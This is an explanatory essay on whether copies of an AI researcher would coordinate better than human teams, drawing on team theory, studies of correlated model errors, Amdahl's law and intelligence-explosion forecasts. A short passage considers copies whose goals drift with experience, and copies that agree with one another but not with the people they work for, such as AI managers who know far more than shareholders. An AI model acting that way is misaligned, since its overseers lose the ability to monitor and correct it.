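An AI researcher that remembers its earlier projects might also repeat itself and keep refining them, as a lasting team does. Starting a copy without those memories would be much easier than recruiting a new colleague, but the copy would have the same training and perhaps the same preferences.

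AI researchers might not face career risk, since they have no students who need a publication. But the people who pay for their computing and experiments would still risk their money and reputations, and they could insist on low-risk projects.

Of the coordination problems that research teams face, AI researchers are most likely to avoid those caused by distance, hierarchy and the need for group agreement. A unified AI researcher would have no distant colleagues, no junior members to overlook and nobody to persuade. A group of copies would be less certain to avoid them. If one copy made the plans and the others only carried them out, for example, the group would resemble a hierarchical human team.

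How much this would help is uncertain, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain. The estimated harm from distance is small, studies of hierarchy have conflicting results, and the evidence for caution in group decisions is only indirect. Coordination probably explains some of the difference between small and large teams. A laboratory that gave a large team's project to a unified AI researcher might get results sooner, but they would probably be nearly as developmental as the large team's.

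## Whether copies of one AI researcher would still need to coordinate

Copies of one AI researcher would probably quarrel less than human colleagues and understand one another more easily. But they would learn different things from their different tasks, so they would still need to combine what they learned. The effort this takes would depend on how they share it.

### Three arrangements

If AI researchers took over the earlier project on whether a compound protects nerve cells, with robots handling the cells, the laboratory could run the researchers as separate copies, each with its own working memory. The copy writing the software would have no description of a dying cell until the copy at the microscope sent one. Groups of AI agents today mostly work this way.

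Pooled copies also work side by side, but they regularly share or merge what they learn. They might all write to and search one database. Alternatively, developers could retrain the model on every copy's experience, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Between updates, pooled copies are as separate as any others.

A perfectly unified AI researcher would by definition have no coordination costs, because every part of the work would always draw on the same memory and goals. Such a system may not be possible, however. A large one would have to run on many computers at once, and if its parts could not stay in sync, it would be a group of pooled copies.

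### Why copies might coordinate better than people

The argument that copies would work together unusually well predates today's AI. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Copies of one emulation might form a "superorganism", a group whose members would accept deletion for the good of the whole. An employer could save the emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. It would also keep the workers' motives alike, since each would start from a state the employer had already tested for loyalty.

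Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument to AI that does not imitate a human brain. Minds without self-interest would have no reason to leave the work to others, so nobody would have to spend time enforcing cooperation. Sotala also expected copies to misunderstand one another less, because each would associate the same word with the same concept. They might also transfer a skill as software instead of teaching it.

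The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar claims in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts has republished. He thought that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the inefficiencies that come from people wanting different things. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases to share everything that any of them had learned in the previous hour.

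In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applied these ideas to a company run entirely by AI. A central AI manager would send out specialised copies of itself and later reabsorb what they had learned. The copies would exchange their internal states directly instead of putting them into words, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. A footnote suggests that copies might do better to keep using something like words, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

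Economists have a different reason to expect AI to make central direction easier. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge a planner needs is local and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens this argument because it turns more local knowledge into data and lets one decision-maker process more of it. Coordinating managers through a central office also requires far fewer links than having them all deal with one another directly.

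Their model compares leaving assets with N local managers and giving them to a headquarters that can process only K of them. If the managers are all alike, centralisation is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the assets, and α is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 laboratories, none of which could achieve anything alone, so α is zero. If headquarters can keep track of 25 of them, the condition holds only if coordination makes extra effort more than four times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, any gain from coordination is enough.

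The result depends heavily on K, but the model takes K as given, so it can't be used to judge whether one AI could follow 100 laboratories. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run by AI, because signals take time to travel. This delay matters for stock trading or a rover on Mars, but few research decisions need an answer within milliseconds.

### The six coordination costs

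The table applies these arguments to the six kinds of coordination cost. Most of the savings depend on an assumption.

| Cost | Separate copies | Pooled copies | Unified AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Lower, if copies understand one another easily | Lower still, if each copy can find what it needs | None between workers, if all parts really share one memory |
| Waiting for others | Lower, if there is computing power to start another copy | Similar, plus waits for updates | None, if it can do every task |
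| Duplicated work | Remains, and could be worse if copies think alike | Limited to work done between updates | None, if it keeps track of what it has tried |
| Combining and checking | Easier to combine, harder to check if copies make the same mistakes | Same as separate copies, plus the work of merging | Little to combine, but no independent check |
| Conflicting interests | None, if copies have a common goal | None, if they keep that goal as they learn | None, if it has one consistent set of goals |
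| Caution in group decisions | None, if one copy can decide alone | Same | None |

Waiting for a busy colleague is the easiest of these costs to reduce. If the chemist were busy, an AI laboratory could start a second chemist in seconds, provided it had the computing power and a free robot.

But dividing work takes extra effort even when everybody is willing and available. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a model in which reading any message takes one unit of time. Suppose a team has to combine four results, and reading a result or a summary takes an hour. One copy needs four hours. Two copies can read two results each, and then one reads the other's summary. They finish in three hours but do five hours of work in total. The extra hour is a coordination cost that isn't caused by selfishness or misunderstanding.

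Even if copies pooled what they learned, each would still have to read it to use it. Bostrom's billion copies could easily store everything they had learned in one database, but that would not put it in each copy's working memory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the working memory of recent models at roughly 200,000 to one million tokens, or up to a couple of thousand pages. If 1,000 copies each wrote 100,000 tokens of notes a day, they would produce 100 million tokens a day, 100 times what the largest of those memories could hold. If every copy read everything, the group would read 1,000 tokens for each one it wrote.

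The copies would therefore have to search the database, and a copy can only search for something it thinks might be there. A copy about to use an antibody would probably check whether the antibody had already failed for another copy. But if a faulty incubator had affected its cells, it might not think to look for a note about the incubator.

Retraining the model on all the copies' experience avoids this problem, because the developers process the notes once and every copy benefits. Patel compares it to the way Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers. It is less clear how well this would work when the copies have learned very different things. Bostrom noted that AI systems can swap memories directly only if they share a standard format. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that copies adapted to different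 tasks could easily merge into one mind with all their skills. The version that was best on average might be much worse at each task than the copy that specialized in it.

Physical distance should be a minor problem for a unified AI researcher. Bostrom calculated that signals traveling at the speed of light could make a round trip between any two parts of an electronic system the size of a dwarf planet in under 10 milliseconds. A more likely limit is how much the AI can take into account at once. If it has to divide its attention among many streams of work and send summaries from one to another, it will face the same difficulty as the copies that shared four results.

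### Whether copies would share goals

Copies of one researcher can have conflicts of interest, because they can want the same kind of thing without wanting the same outcome. Two copies of an ambitious scientist, for example, might both want to be first author of the same paper. Sotala recognised this problem for copied human minds, which might cooperate no better than people do now. Copies agree about outcomes only if their goal does not refer to themselves, such as finding out whether a compound works, whoever gets the credit.

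An AI researcher could have a goal of that kind, since it doesn't need tenure. But a laboratory's instructions could still create conflicts between copies. If it tells one copy to finish the software quickly and another to make the cell counts as accurate as possible, they will disagree about when to stop testing, even though they have the same weights. Human departments have similar disputes, because an organisation has to divide a common goal into smaller goals for its members, and these can conflict.

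Copies' goals might also change as they gain different experiences. Shulman expected this and suggested deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it from the saved original. Language models already work somewhat like this, since each new copy starts from the same weights. Deletion suits short tasks, but deleting a copy that has spent three months on a hard problem would lose what it has learned. Shulman proposed saving a new version after the copy had acquired the information it needed, but this would also save any change in its goals.

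Hanson objected that a mind's values may not be easy to separate from the rest of it. If they were a small file, a laboratory could give every copy the same file and let everything else vary. But if a copy's values are bound up with what it has learned, keeping them the same could require limiting what it learns or checking it constantly. Hanson pointed out that people and other organisms share values closely in small groups and much less in large ones, which suggests that agreement is hard to maintain in large groups. The analogy is limited, because evolution could not restore an animal from a saved file, but it is a reason not to assume that copies would keep the same goals without effort.

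Shared goals may also be less valuable than they seem. Hanson argued that ordinary contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman described, and that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. A copy could agree to the terms of its work before anyone created it. If he is right, copies with somewhat different goals could still make a good team.

Copies could also agree with one another but not with the people they work for. If they all had the same wrong idea of what their employer wants, they would coordinate well but do the wrong research. The economist Theodore Groves wrote in 1973 that employees far down a large organisation may pursue quite different aims from its leaders, particularly when the leaders know too little to monitor them. Patel expects this problem to disappear inside an AI firm but to grow between the firm's AI managers, who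 would know everything about the business, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

A well-designed group of AI researchers seems likely to have much less conflict of interest than a human team, especially on short projects. This would largely remove the coordination problem with the strongest evidence from human teams.

### What shared goals leave unsolved

Economists have studied groups without conflicts of interest since the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with what he called a team because it was a particularly simple form of organisation. He and Roy Radner developed the theory further in a 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) later defined a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Copies of one AI fit this definition better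 than any human team, because their training gives them much the same initial beliefs.

In the basic model, x is the true state of the world. Member i does not see x, only a signal

yᵢ = fᵢ(x),

and follows a rule that turns the signal into an action,

aᵢ = gᵢ(yᵢ).

The team then receives a payoff u(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which every member wants to maximize on average. Since there is only one payoff, nobody gains by lying or doing less than their share. The team may still do worse than a single person who knew x, because each member's action can depend only on what that member has seen.

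For example, one copy might test whether a compound protects nerve cells while another tests whether it is safe for the liver. Each result is equally likely to be yes or no, regardless of the other. The laboratory should go ahead only if both results are yes, and the copy testing the nerve cells has to decide.

If its own result is no, the copy stops the project and is certainly right. If its result is yes, the other is still equally likely to be yes or no, so it will be right half the time whatever it decides. Its chance of being right overall is

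½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

A copy that ran no test and always stopped the project would also be right 75% of the time, so the nerve-cell result doesn't improve this decision until the copy knows the liver result too. A one-word message with the liver result raises the chance of deciding correctly to 100%.

The copies share a goal throughout, but that doesn't help the copy working with nerve cells guess what the other has found. The shared goal does mean it can trust what the other copy reports, whereas a human rival might have hidden a bad result to keep the project going.

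One word takes almost no effort to send, but most research results need more explanation. Whether the compound is safe might depend on the dose or on how old the cells were, and the sender has to judge which details the receiver needs without knowing everything the receiver knows. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) called the choice of what to transmit an important but difficult problem, because more informative messages improve decisions but tend to use more resources.

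Sometimes a team loses little by not communicating. In Arrow's example, each manager knows only how much of one resource is available. The main product needs equal amounts of every resource, and anything a manager holds back has a less valuable use elsewhere. Arrow showed that without communication, each manager should contribute everything available up to the same fixed ceiling.

Suppose two copies each control an instrument that is free for either 10 or 20 hours, with equal probability. An hour on both instruments together is worth 1, and an hour on either one alone is worth 0.4. If the copies cannot communicate, each should give 10 hours to the joint experiment and use any remaining hours separately, which is worth 14 on average. If each knew how much time the other had, the average would be 14.5, so being unable to communicate lowers the average by only about 3%.

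The value of a message therefore depends on how much one copy's best action changes with what another copy knows. Organisations can use this when they divide up work. Garicano and Prat describe a result by the economist Jacques Crémer, who found that a firm should group its units so that whatever passes between the groups is as predictable as possible. A laboratory could do the same by giving one copy the two tests and the decision, and giving another copy a project that rarely affects them.

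Garicano and Prat explain that team theory can show how much better a team would do with more information, but not how much effort it takes to send and understand that information. The theory proves that copies with shared goals can still have coordination problems, but the copies might solve them with very little effort. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects copies to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can begin with the same weights and working memory as an experienced one, and it can read code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell still expects a limit to how many copies could usefully work together at once.

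### When it helps to be alike

Copies benefit from being alike whenever their work has to fit together. For example, two copies writing separate programs would be more likely than two people to assume the same unit of measurement without discussing it.

But the same habit is a disadvantage when copies are searching for something. Suppose 100 copies each choose one of 100 possible approaches to a problem. If they all think alike and choose the most promising one, they cover one approach. If they choose independently at random, each approach has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being missed by all of them, so they cover about

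100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63.

If the laboratory numbers the copies and tells each to take the approach with its own number, they cover all 100.

A little coordination at the start helps a lot here, and copies would follow the numbering rule without complaint, whereas 100 scientists might all want the most promising approach. But the rule requires a list of approaches, and nobody has a complete list of ways to cure a disease, so the copies would have to write one themselves. If they all think of the same ten approaches, numbering and random choice will both leave the other 90 untried. And if one approach is far more promising than the rest, the laboratory may want several copies to work on it, even if that leaves other approaches uncovered.

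In 2002 Prat studied whether a firm should hire people who all see the world in the same way, if the alternatives are equally able, in research that he and Garicano summarise. A similar team is better when one member's action is worth more if the others do something matching. Armies are the usual example, and they train their officers together for years. A varied team is better when one member's action can make up for another's mistake, as in a search. Research includes both kinds of work, since a similar team is better for fitting software to a microscope and a varied one is better for thinking of hypotheses.

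The same trade-off affects group decisions. Five copies that always reached the same judgement would be no more cautious than one. If each had an 80% chance of approving an unusual experiment, all five would approve it 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the five independent people in the earlier example.

Identical copies would also be no better at catching mistakes than a single copy. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good experiments and 30% of bad ones. If two independent reviewers must both approve an experiment, 64% of the good ones pass but only 9% of the bad. Two identical copies would make the same decisions, so 80% and 30% would still pass.

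### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model do not always make the same choices, because language models usually select words with some randomness. But there is good evidence that different models often make the same mistakes, and copies of one model have even more in common.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern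 continues, the errors of AI researchers will become more alike as the researchers improve.

But random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people would often fall for the same one. Kim and colleagues also cite a study that did compare models with people, on creative tasks. It found that different models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were. This finding is more relevant to coming up with research ideas.

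Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared an OpenAI model with three from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and they gave some of their shared wrong answers with high confidence. But the sample was small, and one comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

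*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence that the models think alike than it may seem, because good forecasters' errors are bound to be correlated. If something happens that everyone had rightly given a 10% chance, all their forecasts are wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

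Shared mistakes would make it harder for copies to check one another's work. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An AI laboratory that used one copy to check another could have the same problem. Experiments, calculations and computer-checked proofs would be safer tests, because their results do not depend on the copy's judgment.

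### Whether training could make copies more varied

Trammell accepts that today's copies are too similar, and thinks 100 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, so Trammell expects that further training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. For instance, a laboratory could train some copies on older literature and others on neighbouring fields, or reward a copy for ideas that the others had not proposed.

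More randomness alone may not be enough to make copies explore different ideas. Kim and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and adjusting the randomness of its output did not fix this. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated science, reports that language models' ideas tend to cluster in a few narrow areas and suggests that adding more agents may not help. It also describes newer methods that search for hypotheses unlike those already found, in areas such as molecular design. These methods support Trammell's view that developers can make AI systems explore more widely, although producing a varied list of molecules is much easier than producing a varied group of scientists.

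Discussion could reduce variety too. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that research proposals agents develop together are not independent samples, because they all come from the same conversation. A laboratory therefore has a reason to let its copies think separately before they share anything, even though they might duplicate each other's work.

Variety would also bring back some of the coordination costs that copying was supposed to remove. Copies with different training would share fewer assumptions and need to explain more to one another. They would be harder to merge, and if Hanson is right that values are bound up with the rest of a mind, their goals might differ. A laboratory might limit these costs by using varied copies to propose and criticise ideas, and nearly identical ones to carry out the work.

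## How far research can be split among parallel workers

Some steps in research cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. A biologist may have to see what one dose of a compound does to nerve cells before choosing the next. A thousand colleagues who communicated perfectly would still have to wait for that result, and so would a unified AI researcher. These serial steps limit how much a larger workforce can speed up a project.

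### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program can run on more processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied it to science. If extra workers can speed up a fraction f of a project by a factor of S, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose the nerve-cell project would take one researcher 100 weeks, including ten weeks of experiments that have to follow one another. Ten researchers could do the other 90 weeks of work in nine, so they would finish in 19 weeks, or 5.3 times as fast. A hundred would finish in 10.9 weeks. Ten thousand would do the 90 weeks of work almost immediately, but the project would still take slightly more than ten weeks, which is slightly less than ten times as fast as one researcher.

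Adding AI researchers does not speed up work that only people can do, so that work also limits the gains from adding them. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the benefit of AI to a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between advances that get more AI labour out of the same computing power and advances that widen the range of tasks AI can do. Only the second kind reduces the share left to people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that progress can still accelerate despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

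Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size, but a laboratory with more workers may prefer to attempt more in the same time. Sun and Ni (1992) analysed both cases for computers in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*. If the laboratory spends the full 100 weeks, and the serial experiments still take ten of them, 10,000 researchers can do 900,000 researcher-weeks of other work instead of 90. They could test thousands of compounds in parallel. A large AI workforce might therefore produce far more research without answering any particular question much sooner.

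AI research also has serial steps. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that training a leading model can take three months or more. They say it would partly help to keep improving a model after its main training and to find more efficient training methods. More chips do not always help, because some calculations are serial too. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that certain problems in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation consist of steps that depend on earlier ones, and that no arrangement of parallel processors can solve these problems efficiently.

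### The parallelisation exponent

Nobody knows what fraction of research is serial, so economists usually summarise the effect of adding researchers with a single number. It comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Many growth models of the time predicted that an economy would grow faster whenever it had more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model that fitted the record better. In the notation that AI forecasters now use, its research equation is

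dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The parallelisation exponent, λ, describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises only with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

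The table compares several exponents with Amdahl's law.

| | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.3 | 2.0 times the pace | 4.0 | 16 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 631 |
| Amdahl's law, one tenth serial | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 |

An exponent of 0.7 and Amdahl's law predict almost the same speedup from ten times as many researchers, but their predictions for 10,000 times as many differ by a factor of about 60. A study of a field that grew tenfold would therefore be little help in choosing between them, yet the difference is crucial for a laboratory that plans to run millions of copies of an AI. With any fixed exponent above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, whereas Amdahl's law limits the speedup no matter how many are added.

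### What the exponent combines

Economists often call the reason for an exponent below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. The exponent reflects duplicated work, as the name suggests, but also coordination costs, serial work and the declining average ability of researchers as a field hires more of them. Copying an AI researcher would affect these four causes very differently.

The lower ability of added researchers is the easiest cause of diminishing returns to remove. Suppose a field's 1,000 best researchers each produce one unit of research a year, and the next 9,000 each produce half a unit. Hiring all 10,000 instead of only the best 1,000 multiplies the workforce by ten but output by only 5.5. An economist who counted only heads would infer that output grows as the workforce to the power of 0.74, even if nobody duplicated work or spent time coordinating. Under the same conditions, ten copies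 of each of the best 1,000 would raise output tenfold.

Some duplication would also disappear. Competing companies often pursue the same invention in secret, each hoping to patent it first, but copies working for one laboratory would have no reason to race one another. Rival laboratories would still race, and copies that think alike might repeat one another's ideas. Coordination would probably be easier for copies than for people, but they would still have to share what they learn. Work that must be done in sequence would take as long as before unless the copies also worked faster.

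The exponent for copies is therefore probably higher than the one for people, at least at first. How much higher depends on how much each cause lowers the human exponent, which nobody has measured. Copying could help enormously if the main cause is declining ability, but would hardly help if it is serial work.

### The exponents in AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly chosen the exponent by judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, used 0.75. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used 0.6 and admitted in a footnote that they knew of no good evidence for its value. An earlier model of Davidson's used 0.7. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering that value to 0.1 makes full automation arrive five years later in the model under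 its best-guess settings, and two years later under its aggressive ones.

Good evidence is scarce because steady growth reveals the ratio of λ to β but not λ itself. Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

λ/β = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of researchers).

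Decades of steady growth would not show how large the exponent is, only its ratio to β. If technology grows by 5% a year and the number of researchers by 4%, that ratio is 1.25, which fits an exponent of 0.5 with a β of 0.4 or an exponent of 1 with a β of 0.8. If the laboratory suddenly had 100 times as many researchers, the pace of research would rise tenfold with the first pair of values and 100-fold with the second.

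Forecasters nevertheless most often try to estimate this ratio, usually written r. Once AI does all the research, better AI provides more research labour, which produces still better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report its central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the plausible range extends well below 1.

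Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's separate estimates of the exponent and got 1.40, about twice what the other forecasters assume. This would mean that 100 times as many researchers make progress more than 600 times as fast, which implies that people in a larger field help one another more than they get in the way. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations for the high estimate. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure the workforce by the number of people who had published papers in each area, which may not track the number who were driving progress. The estimate would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what a million copies could do.

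### A comparison of imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) approached the question without historical data, by comparing a future AI company, NormalCorp, with one that has fewer, slower researchers and one that has many more, much faster ones.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
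| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Level of the world's best 100 |

All three companies have the same total computing power over the period. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing so much labour would slow research tenfold, gaining a comparable amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

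They allowed for parallel work becoming less useful by making the workforce grow fivefold in the first step, to 4,000 people, and fiftyfold in the second, to 200,000. The extra staff multiply effective labour by about three in each step, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 in the first and only 0.3 in the second. These exponents are not measurements, but a falling exponent is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a growing AI workforce might divide up the easily divisible tasks first, leaving those that are harder to share.

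Cutting a resource can also do more harm than increasing it by the same factor does good. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, whereas 100 times the water would hardly improve the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this objection themselves but doubt that it matters much. They point out that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so today's balance between researchers and computers is nothing special. A commenter replied that progress might depend on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way because the models have also grown. If so, the growth in computing power is weaker evidence against the objection.

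The comparison is most useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing, but AutomatedCorp would be barely faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why extra labour stops helping much at roughly the current level. The comparison provides little support for any particular figure, such as 20.

### More copies or faster ones

Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed and ability of its researchers rather than their number. When each thought depends on the one before it, a copy that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the sequence 50 times as fast, but adding more copies doesn't speed it up.

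Davidson and Houlden's model shows how much this could matter. They considered replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their central case, labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to improvements in AI software, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of effective labour. The parallelisation exponent of 0.6 applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. The results are therefore:

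- 30 times as many copies: 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8 times the pace
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5, or 5.5 times the pace
- both together: about 15 times the pace

The two changes together provide 900 times as much thinking. If the laboratory used all of it to run 900 times as many copies at human speed, the same formula would give only 7.7 times the pace. If it kept the number of copies the same and made each one 900 times as fast, the pace would be 30 times as high. A real laboratory would lose some total output by running fewer, faster copies, because AI systems generally use computing power more efficiently when they run more slowly. The extra speed would still be worth that loss if much of the work was serial.

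Faster thinking does not make cells grow faster or shorten a training run. If the copies in the nerve-cell laboratory spent half their time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much the replacement that Davidson and Houlden describe would speed up their field. The researchers expected the time needed for experiments to hold back progress even with abundant AI labour. They guessed that the field would move at 2 to 20 times its current pace, but stressed how uncertain they were.

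The limit set by experiments also depends on the formula used. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, more thinking can always compensate for a shortage of computing power, though less and less efficiently. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which more thinking cannot fully compensate. With one plausible setting of that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by a factor of only about 30.

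Better judgement would reduce the delay caused by slow experiments, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Suppose each experiment takes a month, the laboratory can run only one at a time and one idea in ten works. Finding an idea that works then takes ten months on average. If an AI researcher could choose ideas well enough that half of those it tested worked, the average would fall to two months. The researchers in the Forethought interviews also thought that AI could catch subtle bugs before an experiment began and stop unpromising experiments early.

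A laboratory with ten sets of equipment could get some of the same benefit by testing ten ideas at once, so judgement and numbers can partly replace each other. This may not hold for the hardest problems. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If AI researchers become much more able than people, the parallelisation exponent would capture only part of their effect on the pace of research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in a forecasting model that two of its researchers helped to develop.

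### Trammell's ceiling on useful workers

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, objects to using any fixed exponent for a very large AI workforce. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods by building a second identical factory. But two research teams that do identical work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they have different useful things to do at the same time.

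In a factory where robots make robots, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A model with a fixed exponent, however, implies that enough engineers could do it. Better tools might raise the limit. An accurate simulator, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real production line.

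Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". The effective research input, E, is whichever is smaller of the raw input, R, and the amount that existing tools can divide, coordinate and recombine, P:

E = min(R, P).

If a laboratory has enough computing power for a million AI researchers but can usefully employ only 10,000 at once, its effective input is 10,000. Doubling its computing power would add nothing, but better tools that doubled the number it could usefully employ would double its effective input. Trammell gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example of such a tool.

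P probably seldom mattered in the past, because the number of researchers grew slowly enough for tools and organisations to keep up. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as current models.

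The usual models of AI improving itself include no limit on how far research can be split among parallel workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes efficient enough to run two researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows. In both cases two researchers write papers exactly twice as fast as one, and the example would work the same way with two million.

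With a ceiling, the outcome also depends on how quickly P grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as the effective research input would without a ceiling, the usual prediction still holds. If P grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than the research input, progress in the model still accelerates without limit, though less quickly. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress will not keep accelerating. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that AI progress would explode.

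Replacing people with AI could raise P a great deal. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, because copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people. If a laboratory could coordinate 5,000 people but five million copies (invented figures), the ceiling would not limit it until its workforce had grown a thousandfold. After that, adding workers would help only as fast as the laboratory found new ways to coordinate them. The jump would help less with the serial part of experiments, where Trammell thinks laboratories need advances such as faster chips.

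The case for some ceiling on parallel research at any given time is convincing, because without one, enough engineers could redesign a factory in minutes. The argument does not show how high the ceiling is. It could be far above the number of AI researchers any company can afford to run, in which case the older models would be accurate enough in practice. A sharp cut-off is also a simplification, since surplus copies could check results or pursue less promising ideas. Trammell claims only that nobody has measured whether the ceiling would delay an intelligence explosion.

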